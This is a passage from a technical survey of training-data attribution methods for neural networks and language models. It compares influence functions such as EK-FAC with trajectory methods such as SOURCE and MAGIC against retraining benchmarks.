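In their 2024 paper on run-specific leave-one-out, Wang and colleagues ask when an influence function would equal the unrolled score of a document used once, averaged over all the steps where it could have appeared. Their proof assumes that:

1. the weights at every step are approximately the finished weights;
2. the Hessian at every step is approximately the average Hessian at the finished weights;
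3. the learning rate is constant;
4. the number of steps is large.

They argue that such conditions almost never hold, because weights and curvature change a great deal during training and developers usually vary the learning rate. They conclude that influence functions do not adequately estimate even the average effect.

This is a good argument against assuming the two estimates agree, but it does not show that influence functions must fail. The proof shows that the conditions are sufficient for agreement, but not that they are necessary. In the ten-step parcel example, the two estimates converged even though w moved from 0 to 5, which badly violates the first condition. They converged because later steps had erased the effect of the early gradients.

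The number of training steps, T, must be large compared with 1/(ησ) in every direction that affects the query. In the flattest direction of the first table, 1,000 steps would leave the undamped formula wrong by a factor of 100, even if the other three conditions held perfectly. Damping of 1/(ηT) would remove nearly all of that error.

The disagreement between the two papers is narrow because they address different cases. Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe a run that repeatedly samples its data and settles, while Wang and colleagues are mainly concerned with models that see each document once and stop early. Neither proof determines how large the error is for a particular language model.

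### Conditions that predict disagreement

If training stops before convergence, the parameters are still far from their limits along flat directions, so an undamped influence function exaggerates the effect of those directions. Damping based on the learning rates and step count corrects most of this error when gradients and curvature are stable. It cannot correct for a gradient that changed during the run, as the opposite signs after two parcel steps show.

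When a model is trained in two stages, an influence function computed on the combined data treats the final weights as the best fit to all of it, although the second stage may have erased much of the first stage's effect. Suppose a developer trains for 1,000 steps on one dataset and then 1,000 on another of the same size, with a learning rate of 0.1 and the same curvatures in both stages. The table gives the multipliers of g/N, where N is the size of one dataset. The influence function uses damping of 0.005 to match the 2,000 total steps.

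| Curvature σ | Unrolling, first-stage document | Unrolling, second-stage document | Influence function, either document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 23.3 | 63.2 | 33.3 |
| 0.0001 | 98.5 | 99.5 | 98 |

The error can be worse if the second stage also changes the gradients. Suppose w settles at 5 on the original four parcels, and then at 10 on four new parcels that each took 10 days. Removing the 2-day parcel from the first stage has no effect on the final model, because the second stage takes w to 10 from any starting point. But at w = 10 that parcel has the largest gradient of all eight, and an influence function computed on the combined data predicts that removing it would raise w by 1.

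When training makes a single pass over the data, each document's effect on the finished model depends on how much training followed it. A score computed from the final weights cannot account for this. The resulting error is largest in directions where the loss curves sharply, because only the most recent documents still have much effect there.

Suppose an adaptive optimizer multiplies the learning rate for one weight by a constant p. The unrolled multiplier becomes (1 − (1 − ηpσ)^T)/σ. As T grows, this still approaches 1/σ, so the scaling would not matter once training had converged. Before then, the damping that matches it is 1/(ηpT), which differs between weights because p does. With p = 100, the multiplier for a curvature of 0.0001 rises from 99.5 to about 6,300, while the influence function with damping 0.01 still gives 99.

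AdamW is harder to match because p depends on the gradients. Deng and colleagues explain that this makes the update nonlinear in the gradient, so removing a document is no longer equivalent to a simple shift in the weights. AdamW also uses weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero. If p were constant, a decay strength of ω would add damping of ω/p, which again differs for each weight.

**Changing curvature.** An influence function uses the final curvature as if it had applied throughout training. Suppose a direction has a curvature of 1 for 500 steps and 0.0001 for the next 500. The steep steps erase nearly all the effect of the steps before them, so unrolling gives a multiplier of about 51, while the influence function with damping 0.01 gives 99. A change from flat to steep causes little error because the steep steps at the end erase the effect of the earlier ones. Wang and colleagues'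 proof that their method's error stays bounded assumes that curvature falls during training, which is the change that causes large errors in final-weights methods.

Negative curvature causes a different failure, because it makes the effect of an early document grow instead of fade. EK-FAC can't represent this growth because it has no negative eigenvalues, and neither can SOURCE when it uses EK-FAC. At 0.5% growth per step, the top of the range in *MathaMAGICal*, a change would become about 147 times as large over 1,000 steps, whereas every positive curvature in the first table makes it shrink.

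An investigator with a few checkpoints can look for such changes by recomputing the influence function at each one. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) does this throughout the training of a toy model and also measures leave-one-out effects over time. The model's Hessian had many eigenvalues at or near zero, so the calculation needed damping, and the paper uses several damping values. Repeating the calculation this way helps separate real changes in influence from those that depend on the choice of damping.

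## How the methods compare when models are retrained

Theory shows when a final-weights score and a trajectory score should agree, but it takes retraining to find out how far apart they are for a real network and which is more accurate. Four papers from 2024 to 2026 test both kinds of method against retrained models. EK-FAC's scores in these papers range from about zero to 0.70. Much of that spread comes from differences in how the researchers trained the models, what they removed and which target they used.

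### SOURCE against influence functions

Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE in the 2024 paper that introduced it, on tasks ranging from predicting the strength of concrete to fine-tuning GPT-2 on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. For each task, they drew 100 random subsets of the training data, usually halves, and retrained the model between 5 and 100 times on each subset. They averaged the outputs over random seeds, so the target was the model's average output after retraining on a subset.

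When training ran close to convergence, SOURCE beat EK-FAC influence functions on every task if both methods had only one run to work with. These are the linear datamodeling scores for a small network that classifies pictures of clothing, from the FashionMNIST dataset:

| Method | What it uses from each run | One run | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOURCE | Six checkpoints | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| SOURCE, faster version | Six checkpoints, averaged into three | 0.42 | 0.48 |
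| EK-FAC | Final weights | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| TracIn | Six checkpoints | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| HYDRA | Weights at every step | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TRAK | Final weights | 0.08 | 0.26 |

TRAK compresses gradients with random projections and treats the network as linear near its final weights. HYDRA follows each example's gradient from the step that used it, but ignores curvature. The last column combines scores from ten models trained with different seeds.

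SOURCE scored about as well with one run as EK-FAC did with ten. For a question about average behavior, a developer can therefore make up for missing checkpoints by training more models, which is practical for a small classifier but not for a large language model. Averaging also narrowed the gap between the two methods from 0.16 to 0.08. SOURCE had the highest ten-run score on all of these tasks except CIFAR-10.

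To test models that had not converged, Bae and colleagues corrupted 30% of the training labels or target values in two datasets and stopped training after three epochs (passes through the data). Influence functions now did worse than TracIn, which they had beaten before. SOURCE still performed best, and with one training run it typically beat the other methods with ten.

Part of this gap may come from damping rather than checkpoints. The influence functions used damping of only 0.00000001, and an almost undamped influence function exaggerates the effect of flat directions when training stops early. SOURCE avoids this because its formula includes the learning rate and the number of steps. In the same paper's test on linear and logistic regression, again trained for three epochs, SOURCE still beat influence functions with only a single segment, and the gap shrank as training went on. The curvature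 never changes in linear regression, so SOURCE's advantage there probably came mostly from accounting for the early stop. Better-chosen damping could provide much of the same benefit without checkpoints.

Checkpoints do seem to help beyond that. Dividing a neural network's training run into several segments usually gave a higher score than treating it as one segment.

The two-stage experiments asked how data from the first stage affected a model after a second stage on different data. In one, a network was trained on handwritten digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, then on digits rotated by 30 degrees. In the other, an image classifier was trained on cartoons, photographs and sketches, then on art paintings. The queries came from the second stage. SOURCE counted only the effects of first-stage data that survived the second stage, while influence functions had to treat both datasets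 as one. SOURCE again did better, and this comparison more clearly tests the value of trajectory information, because no single damping value can encode which stage used a training example.

Bae and colleagues also tested each method's top-ranked examples, which matter more to an investigator than the order of the whole corpus. They chose 100 correctly classified test examples on each of four tasks, removed the training examples that a method ranked as most helpful, and retrained with three seeds. Removing SOURCE's choices caused more misclassifications than removing those of any other method. This was true even on CIFAR-10, where another method had the best datamodeling score, so the method with the best score does not always have the best shortlist.

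### MAGIC on one fixed run

MAGIC aims at a different target, the replay of one fixed run. Ilyas and Engstrom compared it with EK-FAC and TRAK in three settings:

| Model and training data | Queries | MAGIC, 1% removed | EK-FAC and TRAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 trained on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images | 50 images | 0.96 | About 0.25 |
| Gemma-2B fine-tuned on about 300,000 instructions | 32 exam questions | 0.97 | No better than chance |
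| GPT-2 fine-tuned on 4,608 passages from Wikipedia | 50 passages | Near 1 | Below 0.4 |

The Gemma experiment used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone.

Chen and colleagues later tested MAGIC more thoroughly, although they did not include EK-FAC. They retrained 300 times for each share of data removed and repeated the experiment with several seeds. On CIFAR-10, MAGIC scored 0.91 with 1% removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. On a 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on short stories, it scored above 0.99 in both cases. Derivatives seem to work better for fine-tuning than for training from scratch.

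MAGIC also predicted the size of the change in loss. The predictions from EK-FAC and TRAK were so far off in size that Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to fit on the same chart. The wrong scale does not affect a ranking, but it matters to anyone who wants to know how much worse a model would be without some documents.

The last column is a poor measure of how inaccurate EK-FAC is, for two reasons. First, EK-FAC has no access to the random choices that the retraining held fixed, so its score combines its own errors with the difference between this run and a typical one. Second, the training setups suited MAGIC. The image classifier had some of the changes that make training smoother, and the language models used a version of the Adam optimizer with an extra constant under the square root, which keeps derivatives from growing too large.

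### Four methods on GPT-2

*Bergson* repeats the GPT-2 experiment with SOURCE included. The researchers followed the MAGIC setup, chose a batch size of 64, retrained 400 times and scored 50 queries:

| Method | Rank correlation | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 ± 0.005 | 0.979 ± 0.006 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 ± 0.039 | 0.431 ± 0.048 |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 ± 0.015 | 0.295 ± 0.016 |
| TrackStar | 0.184 ± 0.015 | 0.206 ± 0.015 |

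The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. TrackStar is a final-weights method designed for very large corpora. It compresses each gradient and scales it to unit length, and both steps probably made it somewhat less accurate here.

SOURCE, which uses a few checkpoints, beat EK-FAC by 0.13, and MAGIC, which computes an exact derivative, beat SOURCE by 0.60. SOURCE therefore closed less than a fifth of the gap between EK-FAC and MAGIC. It averages over the order of the batches, so it leaves out some of the information that distinguishes one training run from another.

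The same paper also tests MAGIC on a larger model, with 7 billion parameters, whose developers had filtered dangerous biology out of its training data. The researchers fine-tuned it with LoRA on 130 million tokens, most of them on hazardous topics, and used MAGIC to score every token for its effect on a biosecurity exam. Retraining without the top-scoring 10% of tokens raised the exam loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. This is good evidence that MAGIC found tokens that mattered, but it doesn't show that using the training trajectory was necessary to find them, because the researchers did not try the same removal with EK-FAC.

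### Two EK-FAC scores for the same model and dataset

Vary and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 on WikiText, and their EK-FAC score was 0.464, not 0.257. It is close to the 0.468 that earlier work reported for the same setup, so it is unlikely to be a fluke. The experiments differ in almost every other respect:

| | *Bergson* | Vary and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC scores | Apparently from one model | Averaged over ten models |
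| Target | Replays of one run | Average over five seeds |
| Share of data removed | Not reported | Half |
| Learning rate | Rises to 0.0008, then falls | Constant at 0.00003 |
| Epochs | 4 | 3 |
| Batch size | 64 | 8 |
| Subsets | 400 | 400 |
| Queries | 50 | 481 |

The retraining in *Bergson* was probably a replay, although the paper doesn't explicitly say so. The software can remove an example without disturbing the rest of the run, and MAGIC's score would be hard to explain otherwise. With the noise ratio of 0.39 that Vary and colleagues measured, even a perfect prediction of the average outcome would correlate at only about 0.85 with a single run.

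The noise formula roughly predicts that a score of 0.464 against five seeds would become about 0.48 against unlimited seeds and about 0.41 against a single run. Switching targets therefore explains perhaps a quarter of the difference between the papers.

Averaging over ten models probably explains more. On FashionMNIST, EK-FAC scored a third lower with one model than with ten. The same drop here would take 0.41 to 0.27, almost exactly the *Bergson* result. But fine-tuned models all start from the same weights, so they differ less and should gain less from averaging. In the ASTRA experiments, averaging often raised scores from about 0.5 to 0.6. The same proportional gain here would put the one-model score at about 0.34, leaving a gap of about 0.08 to explain.

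The learning rate may well explain the rest of the difference. Its peak in the *Bergson* run was about 27 times as high, so the weights could move much further in one step and the final gradients could be less representative of earlier ones. The effect of the share of training data removed is harder to guess. Ilyas and Engstrom removed between 1% and 20%, and their EK-FAC scores stayed below 0.4 across that range.

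This arithmetic is inconclusive because it assumes that both setups have the same noise ratio and that an EK-FAC score computed from a run contains no special information about that run. The second assumption is probably a little too pessimistic. A cleaner experiment would compute EK-FAC scores once and test them on the same subsets against both targets. Until someone does that, the difference between MAGIC's 0.983 and EK-FAC's 0.464 shouldn't be read as the value of having the training run.

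### Larger models and a very short run

In September 2026, Liu and colleagues extended the comparison to models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. They continued training pretrained GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Olmo 3 models, each on 512 passages of 128 tokens, for 16 AdamW steps. They then replayed the run 50 times, leaving out one passage each time, and measured the change in loss on 64 queries. This change, the run-specific leave-one-out effect, was the target.

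The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes. The number in parentheses is the time in seconds to score all 64 queries on one B200 chip, excluding training.

| Method | GPT-2, 124 million | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Olmo 3, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, all weights | 0.845 (1,137) | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| AdamW-influence, sampled weights | 0.762 (28) | 0.639 (103) | 0.633 (170) |
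| MAGIC | 0.833 (1,265) | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| SOURCE | 0.773 (846) | 0.275 (28,026) | Out of disk space |
| EK-FAC, full | 0.664 (17) | 0.434 (447) | 0.402 (3,444) |
| EK-FAC, compressed | 0.699 (15) | 0.420 (50) | 0.303 (126) |
| TrackStar | 0.523 (34) | 0.332 (289) | 0.374 (368) |

The sampled version of AdamW-influence tracks ten random sets of 8,192 weights in each layer and averages the results. With sets of 512 weights it was two to three times as fast but less accurate, scoring 0.680, 0.526 and 0.437 on the three models.

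EK-FAC did far better on GPT-2 here than in the *Bergson* experiment, although both targets were replays of one run. This is probably because the run here barely changed the weights. It had only 16 steps and a peak learning rate of 0.00001, so a passage's gradient at the end was nearly the same as when the model trained on it. An early passage also had little time to lose its effect. A final-weights method therefore loses very little information by ignoring the earlier weights in such a run.

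AdamW-influence still beat EK-FAC on all three models. If the weights hardly moved, the extra accuracy probably came from the optimizer state rather than from earlier weights. The GPT-2 results from Deng and colleagues also suggest this, since matching the formula to AdamW raised the score sharply. Liu and colleagues did not give EK-FAC the optimizer state, so their results don't show how much that alone would narrow the gap.

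MAGIC scored 0.833, lower than the 0.983 it reached on GPT-2 in the *Bergson* experiment. AdamW's running averages have almost no history in a 16-step run, which makes its updates respond less smoothly to a missing passage. The run also seems to have used ordinary AdamW, without the extra constant that keeps derivatives from becoming too large. Either could explain the lower score, but the paper does not investigate the cause.

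Small differences in the table mean little. With 50 removals, the correlation for one query has a standard error of roughly 0.1. Averaging over 64 queries reduces this error less than usual because every query uses the same 50 removals. Liu and colleagues also trained each model with only one seed. A second experiment could easily reverse the order of MAGIC and full AdamW-influence. The lead of sampled AdamW-influence over EK-FAC on the two larger models is about 0.2, so it is more likely to last.

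The times depend heavily on the software. MAGIC, SOURCE and TrackStar ran in the Bergson library, and the other rows in dattri-LLM. EK-FAC was about as accurate in Bergson as in dattri-LLM but took ten times as long, at 4,560 seconds on Qwen2.5. A fair estimate is therefore that SOURCE takes six times as long as EK-FAC on that model, rather than 60.

The number of queries also affects which method is faster. On GPT-2, MAGIC took about 20 seconds per query, while EK-FAC took 17 seconds for all 64 queries. For a single CIFAR-10 image, however, Ilyas and Engstrom found that MAGIC took 15 minutes on one A100 chip and was at least 20 times faster than EK-FAC. MAGIC can therefore be the faster choice when only one query matters.

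Sampled AdamW-influence was more accurate than full EK-FAC on Olmo 3 and 20 times faster, but it requires either a record of every step or the ability to replay the run exactly. For anyone who has neither, the relevant comparison is between the two EK-FAC rows. The same software could handle 110 billion parameters by compressing each layer's inputs and output gradients to 64 dimensions. This compression did not lower the score on GPT-2, but it lowered the score on Olmo 3 by a quarter.

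### When the trajectory is worth having

Access to the training trajectory helps most when the question is about one particular run. EK-FAC scored about 0.7 below the best trajectory method in the CIFAR-10 and *Bergson* experiments, and 0.15 to 0.23 below it in the 16-step runs. When the methods were compared against average retraining on FashionMNIST, the gap was 0.16 with one run and 0.08 with ten.

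However, the experiments change the method along with the target. MAGIC was tested only on fixed runs. SOURCE was tested in both settings and beat EK-FAC by about the same margin in each, 0.16 on FashionMNIST and 0.13 in *Bergson*. The very large gains therefore come from combining an exact method with a fixed run.

An exact score for one run might also help answer questions about the average across runs, depending on how much runs differ. By the noise formula, a perfect score for one run would correlate with the average outcome at about 0.85 for fine-tuning GPT-2 and 0.48 for training an image classifier from scratch. The GPT-2 figure is well above what EK-FAC achieved with ten models, but it is an upper limit for removing half the data, and a derivative would be much less accurate for a removal that large. None of these papers tests MAGIC against average retraining.

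Every language-model score in this section comes from fine-tuning or a short continuation of training. The Olmo experiment used 65,536 tokens, while the model's initial training used trillions. *MathaMAGICal* covers language models trained from scratch but does not test EK-FAC on them.

### When a trajectory method does worse

Some trajectory methods had more information than EK-FAC but made worse predictions. On FashionMNIST, HYDRA used the weights from every step and scored 0.16, TracIn used six checkpoints and scored 0.20, and EK-FAC used only one set of weights and scored 0.30. EK-FAC also uses curvature, which the other two leave out, and on a nearly converged model this helped prediction more than the additional weights did.

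SOURCE's result on Qwen2.5 is more surprising, because SOURCE does include curvature. It used two checkpoints for every four steps, took almost eight hours, and scored 0.275 against EK-FAC's 0.43. Liu and colleagues don't explain the result. The optimizer may be one reason, since Bae and colleagues note that AdamW makes part of SOURCE's calculation difficult with EK-FAC, and they substitute a cruder approximation that treats each weight separately. Another possible reason is that SOURCE averages over when a passage might appear, while the replays removed each passage from the one batch that contained it. But both explanations also apply to GPT-2, where SOURCE beat EK-FAC, so the low score could be specific to this model, this run or the software.

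Cutting corners on an exact method is costly as well. Chen and colleagues estimated MAGIC scores for 500 queries from only 50 or 100 backward passes, each through a chosen mixture of queries. These are the results of their most accurate version with 1% of the data removed:

| Backward passes for 500 queries | CIFAR-10 classifier | Language model on short stories |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
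| 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 | 0.91 | 0.995 |

With a tenth of the passes, the scores fall to around the level that EK-FAC reaches in other experiments. The comparison is loose because this experiment did not include EK-FAC. Still, for an investigator with hundreds of separate queries and a limited budget, an approximate version of MAGIC may not be better than EK-FAC.

The *Bergson* paper generally advises practitioners to use the method closest to exact unrolling that their compute budget allows. That is reasonable if they have enough compute for MAGIC. The advice may not hold for methods that need less compute, because SOURCE was slower and less accurate than EK-FAC on Qwen2.5 even though it is closer to unrolling. A small retraining test on the actual model is a better guide than how closely a method approximates unrolling.

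### How similar the scores are

All these experiments compare each method with retraining. They do not report how well EK-FAC scores correlate with MAGIC scores, which someone would want to know before replacing one with the other. The closest measurement is the correlation of about 0.9 that Mlodozeniec and colleagues found in their small concrete-strength network.

The published scores do put limits on the answer for GPT-2. If two sets of predictions have Pearson correlations a and b with the same outcomes, their correlation with each other must lie in the range

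a × b ± √(1 − a²) × √(1 − b²)

In the *Bergson* experiment, a is 0.979 for MAGIC and b is 0.295 for EK-FAC, so the correlation between the two methods' predictions must lie between 0.09 and 0.48. MAGIC's predictions nearly match the outcomes, so a method that predicts the outcomes poorly can't agree closely with MAGIC. The calculation uses averages over 50 queries, so the range describes a typical query and may not hold for every one.

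The limit applies to individual documents as well as to sums over subsets. Chen and colleagues show that when the random subsets all have the same size, the correlation between two methods' summed scores equals the correlation between their scores for single examples. For this model and run, EK-FAC could not replace MAGIC for dividing royalties or reproducing a full ranking. It might still place documents from the same website or on the same topic near the top, but none of these experiments tested this.

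The two methods' rankings could agree much more closely in the 16-step run. MAGIC's rank correlation with the replays was 0.833 and full EK-FAC's was 0.664, so the correlation between their rankings of the 50 passages could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.97. Liu and colleagues had both methods' scores for the same passages and queries, so they could have calculated the actual correlation without further training.

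## What is known for pretrained language models

Retraining tests are practical for a small classifier or a short fine-tuning run, but not for the full training of a large language model. Computing a linear datamodeling score for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model by retraining it on 100 random halves of its corpus, with only one seed per half, would cost roughly $140 million at the prices given earlier. The result would still provide little information about any single document.

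Researchers therefore rely on weaker evidence. They check whether a method retrieves passages that state a fact the model can reproduce, train much smaller models without the high-scoring text, or compare scores across checkpoints from a single run.

### TrackStar

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, scored every passage in a pretraining corpus against thousands of queries. They trained models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on two passes through C4, a collection of English web text with 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens. Their method, TrackStar, takes all its gradients at the last checkpoint:

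1. Compute the loss gradient for each passage and for the answer to each query.
2. Divide each component by the square root of its average squared gradient, which the optimizer keeps during training.
3. Compress the result to 65,536 numbers by random projection.
4. Shrink the directions in which gradients are usually large, judging by a weighted mixture of query gradients and passage gradients.
5. Scale the result to unit length. A passage's score is its inner product with the query.

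The compressed gradients fill 87 terabytes, but the researchers compute them only once and reuse them for every new query.

Step 4 downweights what all the queries have in common, such as the wording of a question template. Suppose the average squared gradient among queries is 100 along a "template" direction and 1 along a "fact" direction, and both are 1 among passages. With a weight of 0.9 on the queries, the mixture is 90.1 and 1, so step 4 divides the components by the square roots, about 9.5 and 1. Suppose a query has gradient (10, 1), one passage has gradient (1, 0) because it only resembles the template, and another has gradient (3, 1) because it also contains the fact. Before step 4, the first passage scores 0.995 and the second 0.975. After it, they score 0.73 and 0.88, so the passage with the fact ranks first.

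The queries were 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located. Chang and colleagues first checked whether the top passages supported the fact. Their measure, mean reciprocal rank, gives a query 1 if the highest-ranked supporting passage comes first, ½ if it comes second, and so on. They then ran what they call a *tail-patch* test: starting from the finished model, they took one more training step on a single retrieved passage and measured the change in the answer's probability. They averaged this change over the top ten passages. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model on the whole corpus:

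| Ranking method | Mean reciprocal rank | Facts with support in the top ten | Rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, which matches words | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko, which compares text embeddings | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar without steps 4 and 5 | 0.003 | 1.5% | 0.04% |
| TrackStar without step 4 | 0.252 | 39.3% | 1.95% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11% |

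TrackStar was much better than word matching at finding passages that make the model more likely to produce a fact, but much worse at finding passages that state it. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, TrackStar's choices raised the answer's probability by 0.90%, while sentences known to state the fact raised it by only 0.52%. Many of TrackStar's choices seem to work by association. For example, for the prompt that Disneyland is named after Walt Disney, the top passage explained that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw. The gap between stating a fact and influencing the model narrowed as models grew and trained on more text.

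Chang and colleagues describe this as a gap between attribution and influence, but the tail-patch test measures influence on the finished model only. It is the further-training target of Wei and colleagues, stopped after one step, which is where scores based on a single gradient do best. It also gives low scores to passages the model learned from long ago. Sentences known to state a fact raised the fact's probability by 1.10% when the model had been getting it wrong, and by 0.32% when the model already had it right. The model may have learned the second group of facts from those same sentences, so the small increase doesn't show that removing them from the corpus would have had little effect.

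### Whether TrackStar needs more than the weights

Step 2 uses the optimizer's stored averages, which a release of weights alone doesn't include, so TrackStar as published is not quite a final-weights method. But it needs only the last saved state, whereas AdamW-influence needs the state at every step.

An outsider can probably do without it. The stored averages estimate how large each weight's gradient usually is, and anyone with the weights and the corpus can estimate that directly. The match won't be exact, because an optimizer averages over whole batches and gives recent ones more weight. Chang and colleagues also found that the correction did much the same job as a curvature matrix computed from passage gradients at the final weights. On the Wikipedia sentences, the results were:

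| Corrections used, all with unit length | Mean reciprocal rank | Rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.266 | 0.65% |
| Curvature matrix only | 0.290 | 0.85% |
| Optimizer averages only | 0.300 | 0.71% |
| Both | 0.295 | 0.87% |

The method in the second row needs only the weights and the corpus, and it performs almost as well as the one in the last row. Mixing query gradients into the matrix, as the full method does, raised the figures to 0.365 and 0.90%. That step needs no training records either, but it was tested only with the optimizer averages.

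### Retrieval with a control

Other final-weights methods also miss many of the passages that state a fact. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) describes an earlier study that used EK-FAC on models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 highest-scoring ones in only 30–55% of cases. In the other cases, the method may have failed, or the model may have learned the fact from something else.

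Sindlinger and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these explanations. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and removed every sentence that contained it from the corpus. They trained one model with those sentences and one without, and kept the test cases that only the first model got right. The first model got these cases right because of the removed sentences, so a good method should rank those sentences highly. The experiment used GPT-2-type models and training sets of 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens.

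The study tested TrackStar, plain gradient similarity and K-FAC, the simpler relative of EK-FAC. The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average but did not always contain the property. How often they did depended on the property, the model's size and the method. This is better evidence than fact retrieval alone, because retraining showed that the sentences mattered as a group. A top-ranked sentence without the property was not necessarily a mistake, since it may also have helped. The study did not include a trajectory method, so it can't show whether training records would have improved the ranking.

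### Influence that changes during training

None of these tests measures when a model learned something. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* calculates influence at each checkpoint and shows how much an example's influence can change during training. Its toy network, which learns the features of eight living things, first separates animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then dogs from cats. The dog example helps the network learn about the sparrow while it is separating animals from plants, but hinders that learning once it starts separating mammals from birds. Retraining without the dog and recording the losses along the way gave the same pattern.

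The researchers also removed the dog for only 100 epochs at a time. This harmed learning about the cat most around epoch 3,000 and helped it most around epoch 6,000. They measured the effect during each 100-epoch window, not at the end of training.

That difference matters for judging final-weights methods. Each living thing has its own input in this network, so a fully trained network fits the cat perfectly with or without the dog. Removing the dog from the whole run would therefore not change the final cat loss, however much the dog had helped or hurt along the way. An influence function at the final weights would also give a score of zero, which is correct even though it uses none of the training history.

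Therefore, if an example's influence score changes during training, a score computed only on the final weights omits something about training. Showing that the final-weights score also mispredicts the effect of removing the example from the corpus would require comparing its prediction with a model retrained without that example.

In the paper's experiments on a Pythia model with 14 million parameters, opening and closing brackets at first helped the model predict each other, but later made those predictions worse. The influence among tokens that repeat an earlier pattern in the text grew for about 30,000 steps and then declined. The researchers used the Bayesian method of Kreer and colleagues, which samples around one checkpoint at a time, so these results measure how sensitive each checkpoint was to the data rather than how much the data had contributed up to that point.

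In a further experiment that did change the training, the researchers trained a 3-million-parameter model several times with the same starting weights and data order, but gave repeated-pattern tokens four times their normal weight during a different 500-step window each time. In the unaltered run, the model's mechanism for continuing such patterns formed at around step 7,000. Extra weight in the earliest windows delayed the mechanism or kept it from forming stably, while extra weight after step 4,000 brought it forward to as early as step 5,000. So the same data can have opposite effects depending on when the model sees it. Developers who control the order of the data need to know this, but they can't learn it from a final-weights score.

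A single score for the whole training run may also fail to show how an example's effect changed during training. Methods such as SOURCE add up an example's effects over the run, and according to the SOURCE paper, help at one stage can cancel harm at another. The total may accurately predict the effect of removing the example and still hide both the help and the harm.

### When data matters most

Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-410M on 1% of the Pile, a large mixed text corpus, and used their data value embeddings to measure how a batch's influence on the final model depended on when it was used in training. They divided each batch's score by its learning rate. Influence was very high for a brief period at the start, low through the early and middle part of the run, and then rose steadily toward the end.

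The survival formula from earlier sections predicts the late rise, since fewer steps remain to erase the effect of a late document. The cause of the early peak is less certain. Wang and colleagues attribute it to large gradients at the start of training, but they approximated Adam with the formula for plain gradient descent, and Adam's scaling should cancel much of the effect of large gradients.

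Their second experiment independently supports the early peak. They trained the model while choosing batches whose gradients resembled those of a validation set, and varied when they did this. Choosing batches only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked almost as well as choosing them throughout. Choosing only during the initial period, less than 4% of the run, gave about half the benefit. These results show that timing matters for data selection, but the experiment did not test the scores of individual documents, because it used gradient similarity to choose the batches.

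This pattern is a problem for influence scores computed from the final weights mainly when the question is about a single training run or when a developer saves certain text for the end of training.

### Movement toward the final weights

Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, removed the query altogether. They score a batch by how much closer it brings the model to its own final weights:

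contribution = (distance to the final weights before the step)² − (distance after the step)²

In the parcel model, w goes from 0 to 3 and then to its final value of 3.5. The first batch contributes 3.5² − 0.5² = 12, and the second contributes 0.25. The researchers divide a batch's contribution among its examples with

2 × (example's update) × (distance still to go) − (example's update) × (whole batch's update)

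The 2-day parcel's own update is −0.25, the batch update is 0.5, and w has 0.5 still to go, so the parcel scores −0.25 + 0.125 = −0.125. The score is negative because the parcel pulled w away from where the run ended. The 6-day parcel in the same batch scores +0.375.

Nishida and colleagues applied this to 18 training runs, each with 154 public checkpoints. Six came from the Pythia suite and ranged from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The models in that suite, described in *Pythia* (2023), all trained on data in the same order. The other 12 runs came from PolyPythias, a companion set that varies the starting weights and data order.

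Early in training, text about literature pointed more strongly toward the final weights than scientific and technical text did, but this later reversed. The pattern was broadly the same across model sizes and seeds, except in one run that other researchers had already identified as faulty. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the share of examples pulling away from the final weights stayed at or below about 1% for most of the first 70,000 steps and reached 8–10% near the end.

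These are patterns in the direction of updates, and they depend on several approximations. The researchers did not have the weights at every step, so they treated all the data between two checkpoints as if the model had processed it at the first. They tested this approximation only on the smallest model, where the estimated contributions had a correlation with the exact ones of 0.62 early in training, 0.81 in the middle and 0.95 late. The evidence is weakest for the early period, when literature stood out. They also assumed plain gradient descent when dividing up a batch.

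A more basic limit is that the measure treats the final weights as fixed, even though removing data would change them. Removing the 8-day parcel would make the run end at 2.5, not 3.5, but the score still measures progress toward 3.5. Early in training, literature could point strongly toward the final weights even if other text could replace it. When Nishida and colleagues instead used TracIn-style scores, with the loss on a particular subject as the query, the shift from literature to science did not consistently appear. They present their findings as a description of training and do not claim to have measured the effect of removing any data.

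### What a study using one checkpoint can establish

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, show how much researchers can learn from EK-FAC without a record of the training run. They studied how language models learn grammatical rules from sentences that don't directly illustrate them. They trained five models with 67 million parameters on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences, and computed influence scores at the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they set aside the sentences that directly illustrated it and took the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences from the rest.

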